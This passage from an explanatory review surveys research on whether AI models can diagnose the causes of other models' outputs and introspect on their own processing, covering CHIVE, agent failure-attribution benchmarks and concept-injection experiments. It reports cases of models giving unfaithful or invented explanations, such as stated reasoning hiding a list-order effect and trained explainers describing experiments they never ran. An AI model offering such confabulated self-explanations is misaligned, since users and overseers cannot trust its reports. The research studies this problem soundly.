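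Adding generic detail to a prompt doesn't always help. In Liu and colleagues' tests, unchanged prompts averaged about 68 on DSG, while BeautifulPrompt, which enriches prompts to make pictures more attractive, averaged about 42. In *Seeing is Believing*, however, text-only rewriting improved the pictures. The effect depends on the rewriter, so researchers need to measure it.

One of TARA's examples shows how little a single repair can reveal. The prompt asked for a "few" white flowers with a "few" leaves in the background, and the first image scored 0.67. Liu and colleagues then generated separate images from the general, matched and short drafts. Each scored 0.67 again, so the matched repair alone had not worked. The image from the combined prompt, which asked for "exactly two white flowers and exactly five leaves", scored 1.00. However, that prompt used numbers the user never gave, and the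 higher score may also have been partly due to chance.

Three comparisons would make a successful repair more informative. The table shows whether the reported experiments include them.

| Comparison | What it would reveal | Visual-anchor method | TARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, new seeds | How often luck fixes the picture | Not in the ablation | An option inside the system, but not a separate comparison |
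| Generic rewrite | How often added detail fixes it | Yes, with text-only rewriting | Yes, by removing the fault labels and matched draft |
| Repair for the wrong type of fault | Whether the named type matters | Not in the ablation | Not in the ablation |

Zhang and colleagues tested whether an image editor, GPT-Image-1.5, repaired pictures better with boxes and descriptions of the faults from their detector than with the caption alone. Two people compared the results for 873 pictures without knowing which was which. They judged the two versions equally good in 87 per cent of cases, preferred the one made with the detector's output in 10 per cent and preferred the other in 3 per cent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the many ties to a strong editor and good starting pictures.

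The most important omission is a comparison with repairs meant for the wrong type of fault. For the picture with four cows, researchers could apply the colour repair and write "brown cows, the cows coloured solid brown". If that produced three cows as often as the counting repair did, the counting repair's success would not be evidence that the diagnosed type was right. TARA's ablation shows that matched wording beats generic wording, but not whether the match itself matters or whether any equally specific instruction would work as well.

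Even a good result on that test would confirm only the type of fault, which is usually visible in the picture. To test a claimed cause, researchers would need to take pictures with faults they had deliberately caused and try repairs aimed at different possible causes.

A failed repair is equally hard to interpret. *Seeing is Believing* acknowledges that no prompt can supply an ability the generator lacks, and gives drawing exactly 15 identical objects as an example. If a chatbot correctly says that a generator can't count that high, every rewritten prompt should fail, so a test that counts only successful repairs would mark the diagnosis wrong.

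## How well models explain other models from the transcript alone

Nobody seems to have measured how often a chatbot correctly explains why an image generator produced a given image. Researchers have measured how well language models explain other language models, because a text model is easy to rerun with a changed prompt. All the scores below come from text or from agents that work mainly in text, so applying them to images is an extrapolation.

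The closest large test is by Karvonen and colleagues. They used CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated system that looks for odd behaviour in a target model and runs experiments to explain it. With it, they traced Gemma's mistake about the randomNum function to the names of the function's two parameters.

### Finding causes by experiment

CHIVE works in four stages:

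1. **Sample.** The target answers each prompt 30 times. The main test used 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations between people and chatbots.
2. **Screen.** Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 per cent of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for deciding whether an answer shows the behaviour, and this question stays fixed from then on.
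3. **Investigate.** Opus 4.6 edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and has another model count the behaviour again. It runs about 10 to 15 such experiments, some of them aimed at rival explanations.
4. **Verify.** Opus 4.6 rates how well the experiments support the explanation, in five separate readings. The researchers keep investigations that average at least 8 out of 10.

The table shows how renaming the parameters and making other edits affected the error in the randomNum case. The last column uses the researchers' thresholds of 50 percentage points for identifying a cause and 15 for ruling one out.

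| Edit to the prompt | Answers with the error | Shift in points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | | |
| Rename both parameters "a" and "b" | 3% | 83 | Cause |
| Rename only "max" | 17% | 70 | Cause |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% | 43 | Left out |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% | 30 | Left out |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% | 13 | Not a cause |
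| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% | 7 | Not a cause |

A comment explaining the parameters barely helped, which few readers would have guessed. Edits like this make the test hard because they seem sensible but turn out not to work.

### Judging a proposed cause

Karvonen and colleagues turned each investigation into up to two true and two false claims. Each claim describes the behaviour, its usual frequency and an edit, and states that the edit would change that frequency by at least 30 points. The true claims use edits that count as causes, and the false ones use edits ruled out as causes. The thresholds for counting an edit as a cause and for ruling it out are far enough apart that sampling noise rarely determines which claims are true. The model that worded the edits was not given their results.

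The explainer in this test, which the researchers call a predictor, estimates the probability that a single claim is true by reading the claim and the transcript, without being able to run anything.

The 1,408 investigations of Gemma-3-27B produced 4,433 claims. Many were about effects with no clear mechanism, such as a character's name changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording, so the researchers kept only claims with a concrete mechanism and balanced true and false ones. They then dropped claims whose effect did not reproduce or whose edit changed several things at once. This left 1,294 claims, 682 true and 612 false.

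The main score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely to be true than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order matters, so a predictor that gave every true claim 90 per cent and every false claim 80 per cent would score 1, despite being badly overconfident about the false ones.

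Opus 4.8 scored 0.814, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.819 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.793. Even GPT-5.5, the best of the three, ranked the false claim above the true one in nearly one pair in five. When the researchers converted Opus 4.8's probabilities into yes-or-no answers, it judged 73 per cent of the true claims and 74 per cent of the false ones correctly, well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

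A user would probably do worse with the same explainer, because most of the causes one might suspect are wrong. Suppose there are five candidates and only one is real. An explainer with Opus 4.8's rates would accept the real cause 73 per cent of the time and each of the others 26 per cent of the time. When it accepts a cause, the chance that it is right is

(0.2 × 0.73) / (0.2 × 0.73 + 0.8 × 0.26) = 0.41

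The filtering also raised the explainers' scores by a few points compared with the full set of claims. But nobody knows the best possible score, because some effects may be unpredictable without running the experiment.

Gemini did slightly worse than the other two predictors even though it and Gemma both come from Google, and this gives no sign that coming from the same company helps. Tools that read Gemma's activations didn't raise the scores either, so the predictors were probably relying on general knowledge of how language models behave.

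An explainer may do better when it can see the target's written reasoning. With Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, the transcript-only score was 0.81 when the target answered directly and 0.87 when it reasoned in writing first, though the claims also differed between the two cases. But the reasoning can mislead. When asked to choose two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them, Qwen3-8B always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and in its reasoning it called the show a big hit. The show was also first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, Qwen3-8B chose it in only 4 of 30 answers. An explainer that relied on the reasoning would have named popularity as the cause and missed the effect of list order.

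### Proposing a cause and choosing the right one

In the claims test, the explainer judges whether a proposed cause is real. When a user just asks "why?", the explainer also has to come up with the cause. Karvonen and colleagues tested that ability separately on four behaviours. Some of the researchers had helped explain these behaviours in earlier work using an interpretability tool, which reads a model's internal states.

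Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 were given a description of each behaviour without its cause and asked for the five most likely explanations. Each model did this ten times per behaviour. Both models' training data predated the publication of the causes. The table shows how many of the ten lists had the published cause first, and how many had it in the top three.

| Behaviour | Published cause | Opus 4.1: first / top three | Opus 4.5: first / top three |
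|---|---|---|---|
| Answers an English prompt in Russian | Training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies | 9 / 10 | 3 / 6 |
| Gives the right answer and ignores a faulty calculator result | It had already worked out the answer itself | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Completes a rhyming couplet | It had planned a rhyme word before writing the second line | 2 / 8 | 7 / 10 |
| Keeps stating a wrong answer after reasoning to the right one | It had memorised the problem with a wrong answer | 10 / 10 | 6 / 10 |

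Opus 4.1 ranked the published cause first in 31 of 40 lists and in the top three in 38. Opus 4.5 ranked it first in 26 of 40 and in the top three in 36. The test was small, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have influenced what they included. Even so, the results suggest that coming up with the right idea is often the easy part of diagnosis. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model would rarely need more than 10 to 100 guesses to get approximately the right cause of an odd behaviour.

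A chatbot normally gives its user one explanation, not a list of 100. In the dairy farm case, a current chatbot could probably think of both the training photographs and a hidden rewrite as possible causes. But it would have trouble telling which one put the cows on pasture, because the picture is consistent with both.

### When the explainer can say anything

Another of their experiments compared free explanations with answers to a pointed question. The researchers planted a cue in the target's prompt. In one version, the target judged who was in the wrong in posts from a Reddit forum after the user said something like "I'm pretty sure the poster is not the asshole". In the other, the target answered multiple-choice exam questions with a cue such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)".

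The target's answer agreed with the cue in every case. In half the cases the cue had caused the answer, and in the other half the target gave much the same answer without it. Opus 4.8 read each transcript as an outsider and either explained in its own words why the target had answered as it did, or answered yes or no to whether removing the cue would change the answer. Each cell in the table shows how often Opus blamed the cue when the cue had mattered, followed by how often it blamed the cue when the cue hadn't mattered.

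| Target and task | Free explanation | Yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Reddit posts | 100% / 100% | 67% / 12% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, Reddit posts | 100% / 100% | 32% / 3% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam questions | 90% / 43% | 75% / 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam questions | 91% / 36% | 62% / 3% |

When Opus explained the Reddit verdicts freely, it blamed the user's opinion every time, so its explanations were no better than chance at separating cases where the opinion mattered from cases where it didn't. It could partly tell them apart when answering yes or no. It did better on the exam questions, perhaps because a model can reach a correct answer without a professor's opinion, and more of the answers were correct in the cases where that opinion didn't matter.

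This is probably the most relevant result for someone using a chatbot. An explainer asked "Why did it say that?" may name a conspicuous reason, such as the user's stated opinion. Asking "Would it have said the same without my opinion?" makes the explainer consider the alternative. The equivalent question for a picture is whether the cows would still be outdoors without the word "typical". Whether that wording improves diagnoses of images is untested.

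Training did not reliably fix free-form explanations. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to explain their own answers, using CHIVE's reports as examples. Each report listed causes and the experiments supporting them, so the trained models learned to describe experiments they had not run. Five other models, from the small Gemma-3-12B up to Opus 4.8, then tried to predict the effects of edits with and without these explanations.

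Explanations from the untrained models made no difference. Those from the trained models helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate. The strong predictors could already work out a good deal from the transcript, and they did worse when they relied on false predictions. The models were explaining themselves, but a false diagnosis from an outside explainer could mislead a knowledgeable reader in the same way.

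### Finding the step where a team of agents failed

The randomNum mistake came from one model and one prompt. An image product is more like a chain, in which a chat model writes a prompt, a generator draws the image and a filter checks it. The nearest text equivalent is a *multi-agent system*, in which several language models, called agents, share a task by searching the web, running code and passing messages. *Failure attribution* means working out which agent was responsible for such a system's failure, and at which step.

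Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the Who&When benchmark for this task. It contains 184 logs of failed attempts by 127 systems. They define the error to look for through a counterfactual. Write *Z*(τ) = 1 if the run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run that results from replacing the action at step *t* with a correct one and letting the rest follow. The decisive error is at

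*t*\* = the earliest *t* for which *Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

Three experts read the logs and judged where this step was, without rerunning the systems. The work took 84 hours in total, and each expert was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their first labels.

When OpenAI's GPT-4o read the logs, the best method for finding the responsible agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time, and the best method for finding the responsible step was right only 14.2 per cent of the time. On the shorter logs, which had at most ten steps, GPT-4o found the right step about 13 per cent of the time when it read the whole log at once, compared with 19 per cent for picking a step at random. It did better when it went through these logs one step at a time.

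Newer models are much better at finding the step that caused a failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on the Who&When benchmark, where the short logs average 9 steps and the long ones 29.

| Explainer | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
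| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short and 28 long logs, so a single long log changes a score by 3.6 points and the ranking of the models means little. The benchmark has also been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on it. But the gap between agent and step accuracy on the long logs is large for every model.

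### Why the step is harder to find

A long log has more steps than agents, so there are more ways to pick the wrong step than the wrong agent. Errors also spread between steps. *RecordRoute* (2026) gives an example in which one agent makes a false claim and another repeats it, so the error appears at both steps. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), GPT-5.1 often picked a later step in the same chain of errors, such as submitting the bad answer, instead of the step where the chain began.

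Explainers may miss early errors because a bad plan can look reasonable until something that depends on it fails. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced another benchmark, built from 220 failures of three systems. For one system, Magentic-One, explainers found the right step in 52 per cent of cases when it was in the last third of the run, but in only 8 per cent when it was in the first third. The other two systems did not show this pattern.

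Which step counts as the cause of a failure sometimes depends on the definition. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent fails to catch it. Who&When would generally label the invention as the cause, while Chen and colleagues choose the failed check because the system could still have recovered until then. An explainer could therefore understand the failure perfectly and still be marked wrong for choosing the other step.

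Describing a failure is easier for explainers than locating it. *VERSE* (2026) reports that reading a log identifies the kind of failure far more reliably than the step where it began. Similarly, image checkers can report a wrong count or a swapped colour without identifying which stage produced it.

Part of the problem may be in how models answer. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of small models as the models read the logs. On short logs, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model named the right step at most 14 per cent of the time, but the classifier found it from the model's activations 48 per cent of the time. The activations could therefore contain information that the model's answers leave out, much as Opus 4.8's free explanations left out distinctions that its yes-or-no answers showed. However, the classifier was trained on labelled logs from the same benchmark,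 so it may have partly learned where the labelled steps tend to be.

### Scores that don't depend on labels

A known weakness of these benchmarks is that the labelled step can sometimes be guessed from its position alone. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore reports accuracy as the gain over such a guess.

Planting errors makes the labels more reliable but can leave clues to where the errors are. Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When with 12,326 failures, inserts an error into a successful run and keeps the result only if the run then fails, as *ReCast* (2026) explains. For one of its agents, inserting an error always left the later steps in the log without written reasoning. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that choosing the last step with reasoning located the error 99.7 per cent of the time. A test that plants causes in pictures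 could have the same problem, for instance if every rewritten prompt produced pictures with the same lighting.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that labels made by reading a log can't separate a cause of the failure from something that merely happened alongside it. This applies to labels from human experts as well as those from language models.

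*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests explanations without labels by rerunning part of the failed task. The explainer reads an agent's failed run in a simulated shop's back office (66 steps on average) and is told that the run failed. It chooses one step and one replacement action. The researchers then restore the simulation to that step, make the replacement and let the original agent continue, repeating this five times. As a placebo, they do the same with the agent's original action. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the placebo, so an explainer gets no credit for failures that a second attempt would have fixed anyway.

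One study tested 13 leading models on 62 failures. The highest scorer, xAI's Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points. None of the differences between models was statistically reliable after correcting for the number of comparisons, and five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points, so guessing where to intervene from a step's position works much less well here.

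The 51-point gain in *ReplayRCA* isn't directly comparable with finding the labelled step in about a third of long logs, because *ReplayRCA* counts any step that rescues the run. A late repair can do that without fixing the original mistake, so the result is evidence that leading models can often find something useful to change by reading alone, but weaker evidence that they can identify the original cause.

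### From text targets to image generators

CHIVE's predictors had advantages that a chatbot explaining a picture usually lacks. They saw the target's full prompt, and every claim was about an edit to that prompt. They also knew how often the behaviour occurred, whereas someone with one farm picture doesn't know whether the same request produces a pasture every time or one time in twenty.

Explainers can be less accurate when a transcript omits inputs. Chen and colleagues compared explainers that saw the complete record of a run with explainers that saw only what each agent wrote. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, accuracy fell from 66 to 54 per cent for identifying the responsible agent and from 30 to 17 per cent for identifying the responsible step. They also estimate that the logs in Who&When, which omit those inputs, are too incomplete for a reliable diagnosis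 in at least 21 per cent of cases. An ordinary user of an image product often has even less information, because the only output is the finished picture and the rewritten prompt, the hidden instructions and the seed may all be missing.

The explainer is also more similar to a target model that writes text than to an image generator. Two language models have learned from similar text and produce answers in the same way, so one may be fairly good at predicting what would cause errors in the other. A model that has learned how programmers use "max" and "min" can explain why those names might mislead Gemma. But the explainer does nothing like removing noise from a picture, so its explanation of why a fourth cow appeared must come from what people have written about image generators.

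Prompt rewriting is an exception because a language model usually does it. An explainer could plausibly guess that a model asked to expand "A dairy farm" would add green grass and a blue sky. The text results probably apply best to this stage, if the explainer knows the prompt was rewritten. They apply least to the seed, because it has no meaning to reason about.

On Who&When, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o was often wrong about individual failures, but its diagnoses of one system, taken together, correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. A company could similarly pool a chatbot's diagnoses of a thousand faulty pictures to find which stage needs attention. This would fail if the chatbot kept making the same mistake, such as blaming the user's prompt whenever it was unsure.

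## How diagnosis differs from introspection

In most of the text experiments, the explainer was separate from the target. A user would have reason to expect a better answer from the target itself only if the target could use information about its own processing that an outsider lacks. People usually call this ability introspection, but researchers define the term in different ways.

### Two definitions

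Comşa and Shanahan (2025) proposed a "lightweight" definition of introspection for language models. Under this definition, a model introspects if it accurately describes one of its internal states or mechanisms, and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the description.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that this definition is too broad. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, shows them the thermometer when they wake, and asks whether they have a fever. The person reads the thermometer and answers correctly. The lightweight definition counts this as introspection because the answer is accurate and the person's body temperature caused it through the thermometer, even though anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer just as well.

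Song and colleagues say that a system introspects if it gets information about its internal states through a process that is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The third party has no special knowledge of the situation, and the system's own process doesn't have to be perfect.

The definition includes a condition about effort because an outsider with enough time and equipment can learn a great deal about a network. Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to trace how Claude handled a short prompt. If Claude could reliably report the same facts in a sentence, it would be introspecting under this definition, even though the researchers could eventually find them too. A model that infers its state by rereading its own text would not be introspecting, because an outsider can read the same text with the same effort.

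The stricter definition of introspection requires *privileged access*, meaning information a model has about itself that an outside observer with the same inputs and outputs lacks. This definition is more useful to someone who wants an explanation, because without privileged access there is no reason to trust a model's account of itself more than an equally capable outsider's.

### Asking a model about its temperature

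Comşa and Shanahan illustrated their definition with a model that seemed to report its own temperature correctly. In a language model, *temperature* is a setting that controls how adventurously the program picks each token. If the network gives token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, the program picks it with probability

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where *T* is the temperature. Take two possible tokens with probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the probabilities become about 99 and 1 per cent, and at 2 they become 75 and 25. At 0 the program simply picks the token with the highest score.

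Song and colleagues suspected that models were judging the style of their text. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures found mostly in the game *World of Warcraft*). Each model then had to say whether its temperature was high or low, given what it had written. The team varied the real temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and ran each prompt three times at each setting.

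All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after a request for a crazy sentence and a low one after a request for a factual sentence, regardless of the actual setting. Three of the four also reported a high temperature more often for fictional creatures than for elephants.

In a second experiment, the four models judged sentences that they or the other models had written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5. They saw each sentence and were told what kind of sentence the prompt had requested. They did no better than chance, and neither did the models that reported their own temperature while writing. Self-reports were no more accurate than one model's judgements of another.

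This is good evidence that these models had no useful access to their temperature, but temperature is unusually hard to introspect on. The program that picks the tokens uses this setting, and the network never receives it. At best, the network could detect that the program kept picking tokens to which it had assigned low probability. The comparison also put the self-reports at a slight disadvantage, because a model running at a temperature of 2 wrote its self-report at that temperature, while the outside judges ran at 0. States that the network computes itself might be easier to report.

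### Comparing a model with an outsider

The standard test for privileged access compares a model's account of itself with another model's account based on the same evidence. Psychologists have made a similar comparison with people. In the research that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed in 1977, people's accounts of their own behaviour often matched observers' guesses. Such a match gives no sign that people used information the observers lacked, though both groups may have guessed correctly.

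With language models, researchers can also train the outsider on the target's past behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict itself and a second model to predict the first, using the same number and mix of examples. The questions were hypothetical. For instance, a model might be asked what the second character of its answer would be if it were told to continue a list of animals. It had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

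On kinds of task not included in training, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4 per cent of the time, compared with 36.6 per cent for Llama predicting GPT-4o. Since each model predicted itself better than the other model did, a difference in general ability can't explain both results. More training data didn't help GPT-4o much in predicting Llama, as its accuracy levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples.

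Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but did not train it to predict its new behaviour. On questions where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

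"Looking Inward" suggests that the models use *self-simulation*. Asked for the second character of the answer it would give, a model internally works out the answer, then reads off the character. Self-simulation would give the model an advantage over an outsider, but it isn't a memory of an earlier run. It would also explain why the models failed to predict properties of long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, because a network can't compute a whole story internally before writing a token.

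A model asked whether it would have given the same answer without the user's opinion could in principle diagnose itself by simulating its response to the question without that opinion. But in a similar test, Binder and colleagues found that Llama had no advantage in predicting its own behavior. They trained models to predict whether Llama would be swayed by hints or by follow-ups such as "Are you sure?" Llama was right about itself 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5 per cent of the time. These are older models, but the result matters for diagnosis because Llama's advantage in predicting what it would write did not extend to predicting what would influence it.

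### Whether similarity explains the advantage

A model might predict itself well simply because it is more like itself than any other model is. If a company trained the same model twice, changing only the random starting values, each copy would probably predict the other well, though neither would have access to the other's internal states. To show privileged access, a model has to predict itself better than a closely similar model can, and Llama and GPT-4o are quite different.

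Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for similarity across 21 openly available models. They used pairs of sentences in which one was grammatical and the other was not. For each pair, they measured a model's preference in two ways. The direct measure was the difference between the log probabilities that the model gave the two sentences:

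Δ = log *P*(sentence 1) − log *P*(sentence 2)

For the other measure, they asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable. They then tested how well model A's stated preferences matched model B's direct preferences, for every pair of models, including each model paired with itself. In simplified form, their analysis fits the equation

match(A, B) = *a* + *b* × similarity(A, B) + *c* × same(A, B)

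where "same" is 1 if A and B are the same model and 0 otherwise. If *b* is positive, similar models match each other better. If *c* is positive, a model's answers match its own preferences better than similarity can explain, which would be a sign of privileged access.

The study found that models matched each other more closely the more similar they were, but found no sign that a model matched itself better than this similarity predicted. If anything, models matched themselves slightly less well. A second experiment, in which models chose the better next word for a passage, gave the same result.

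This is a careful control, but the two measures were only weakly correlated. In the grammar experiment, the correlation never exceeded 0.25, even within one model, so a small advantage would have been hard to see. The models also weren't trained to predict their own behavior, which Binder and colleagues had found necessary. The result doesn't overturn theirs, but it shows that a model's advantage over a very different model can have an ordinary explanation.

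Models could have privileged access to how they process information, as well as to what they will write. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this the privileged access hypothesis. It holds that a model trained to explain its own computations will do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, lists it among the field's core hypotheses.

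The target in the main experiment was Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers extracted *features*, which are patterns in the model's activations that appear in response to related inputs. A feature that appears for "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might represent city names. The researchers fed each feature into an explainer and trained it to describe what the feature represented. The first column of scores shows how closely the descriptions of new features matched reference descriptions. The second shows how well the explainers' descriptions of whole activations, which they had not seen in training, predicted where those patterns appeared. Both scores have a maximum of 100.

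| Explainer | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its chat version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with an untrained converter | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a pre-trained converter | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Description of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

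The target did better than Qwen and the much larger Llama, which Li and colleagues take as evidence of privileged access. But the target's predecessor, a different model, did just as well. The larger Llama needed a converter because its activations have a different size from the target's, and it improved greatly when the researchers first trained the converter to align the two models' activations. Li and colleagues also found that explainers more similar to the target gave better descriptions.

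Similarity therefore seems to explain most of the advantage in this experiment. An explainer does well if it represents information much as the target does, even if it is a different model. Under the stricter definition of introspection, the predecessor is a third party that did equally well with about the same amount of compute. The test also gave the explainer the activation pattern, whereas a chatbot asked to explain itself would have to find the relevant pattern.

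Li and colleagues report an advantage for the target on two other tasks. In one, the explainer had to predict how the target's answer would change if part of the prompt, such as a hint, were removed. That is close to the kind of causal question a user asks.

### Explaining behaviour from inside and outside

Mayne and colleagues tested ordinary explanations of answers from models given no special training. The table breaks down the earlier comparison by model family, showing the normalised gain from a model's own explanation and from one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Some differences look slightly off because of rounding.

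| Model family | Own explanation | Outside explanation | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, by a small but statistically clear 1.7 to 4.3 points. Explanations from outside models still provided 88 to 95 per cent of the benefit, even though those models were explaining their own answers rather than the target's.

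Some of the advantage may come from written reasoning. A model that reasons in text before answering can reread that text when it explains itself, which would not be introspection. But the Gemma models don't write out such reasoning, and they still had an advantage of 1.7 points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of an introspective effect. The advantage could also come from similarity between the explaining model and the target, because every outside explanation came from a different model family. A fairer comparison would use explanations from a close relative of the target that had given the same answer.

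Karvonen and colleagues ran the comparison on the CHIVE claims, which state that a particular edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on claims about themselves and on claims about each other. Each model learned to judge claims about the other as well as the other judged claims about itself. This is the most relevant comparison for diagnosis, because the claims were about the causes of a wide range of naturally occurring behaviour. Similarity between the models does not easily explain the result, since Qwen and Llama come from different companies.

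*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on the other side. It compares a model with its own earlier version, which is about as similar as another model can be. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change without a particular cue, such as a hint in an exam question. The correct answers in the training data came from the model's behaviour before training. Training changed that behaviour, so some of those answers no longer described the model by the end.

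For example, the original model might answer A with the hint and B without it, while the trained model answers B both times. If the trained model had only memorised the explanations it was trained on, it would describe its answer as changing when the hint is removed. If its explanations follow its current behaviour, it would describe its answer as staying the same.

When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanations fitted its new behaviour better in 79 per cent of cases for exam questions with hints, 82 per cent for judgements of Reddit posts and 63 per cent for decisions about whether to refuse a request. The training included a penalty for changes in the model's ordinary answers. Without it, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

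Guo and colleagues also copied the network's activations on one exam question into its processing of another, and measured how this changed the answer and the explanation. Copying at places that changed the answer tended to change the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. The explanations therefore seem to reuse part of the computation that produces the answers. The researchers use "introspection" only for explanations that match a model's behaviour, and don't claim that the model is aware of itself or has access to all of its computation.

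This result doesn't necessarily contradict the CHIVE comparison. Guo and colleagues looked at the cases where two versions of a model differed, and an effect confined to those cases may barely change overall accuracy. They also asked about a few types of cue repeatedly, whereas the CHIVE claims covered many kinds of causes. A model might learn to consult its own processing for a familiar question but not for an unfamiliar one. On present evidence, privileged access can exist, but there is no good reason to expect that it makes a model's explanation of its own behavior much better than a good outsider's.

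### Planting a concept in the network

Comparing a model's reports about itself with an outsider's guesses can fail to detect introspection when the outsider guesses well. For example, a person may know they are hungry because they feel it, but a colleague who knows they skipped lunch can guess it just as reliably. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing one of the model's internal states and checking whether its report changes too.

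In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could detect a concept added to their activations. He recorded a model's activations when someone asked it about a particular word, then subtracted its average activations for other words to get a pattern representing that word. He then added the pattern to the model's activations, a technique he called *concept injection*, while the model answered a prompt that explained that researchers might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one.

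With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before using the word for the concept, so it couldn't have worked out the answer by reading its own text. The injections also didn't make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

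Lindsey sets four conditions for an introspective report. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the internal state it describes, and that dependence must run inside the network rather than through the model's earlier output. This third condition excludes cases like the thermometer. Fourth, the model must internally represent that it is in the state, rather than just produce a word. Lindsey did not directly demonstrate that models meet this last condition.

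In one trial, Lindsey injected the pattern for "ocean", and the model said it detected no injected thought, then added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. The injection had affected its output, but its report about its own state was wrong. Even in successful trials, the model often added details about what the thought felt like, which Lindsey warns it may have made up. A user who asks a chatbot to explain itself could receive the same mixture of accurate and invented claims, with no way to tell which is which.

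The experiment shows that a model can sometimes report an internal state, but not that it can explain its behaviour, since detecting a disturbance is much simpler than identifying what caused an answer.

### When a separate system made the picture

Under either definition, a chatbot that explains a picture made by a separate generator does so from the outside, like a doctor reading a patient's thermometer. The doctor can't feel the fever but may still diagnose it correctly, and may know more about its cause than the patient does.

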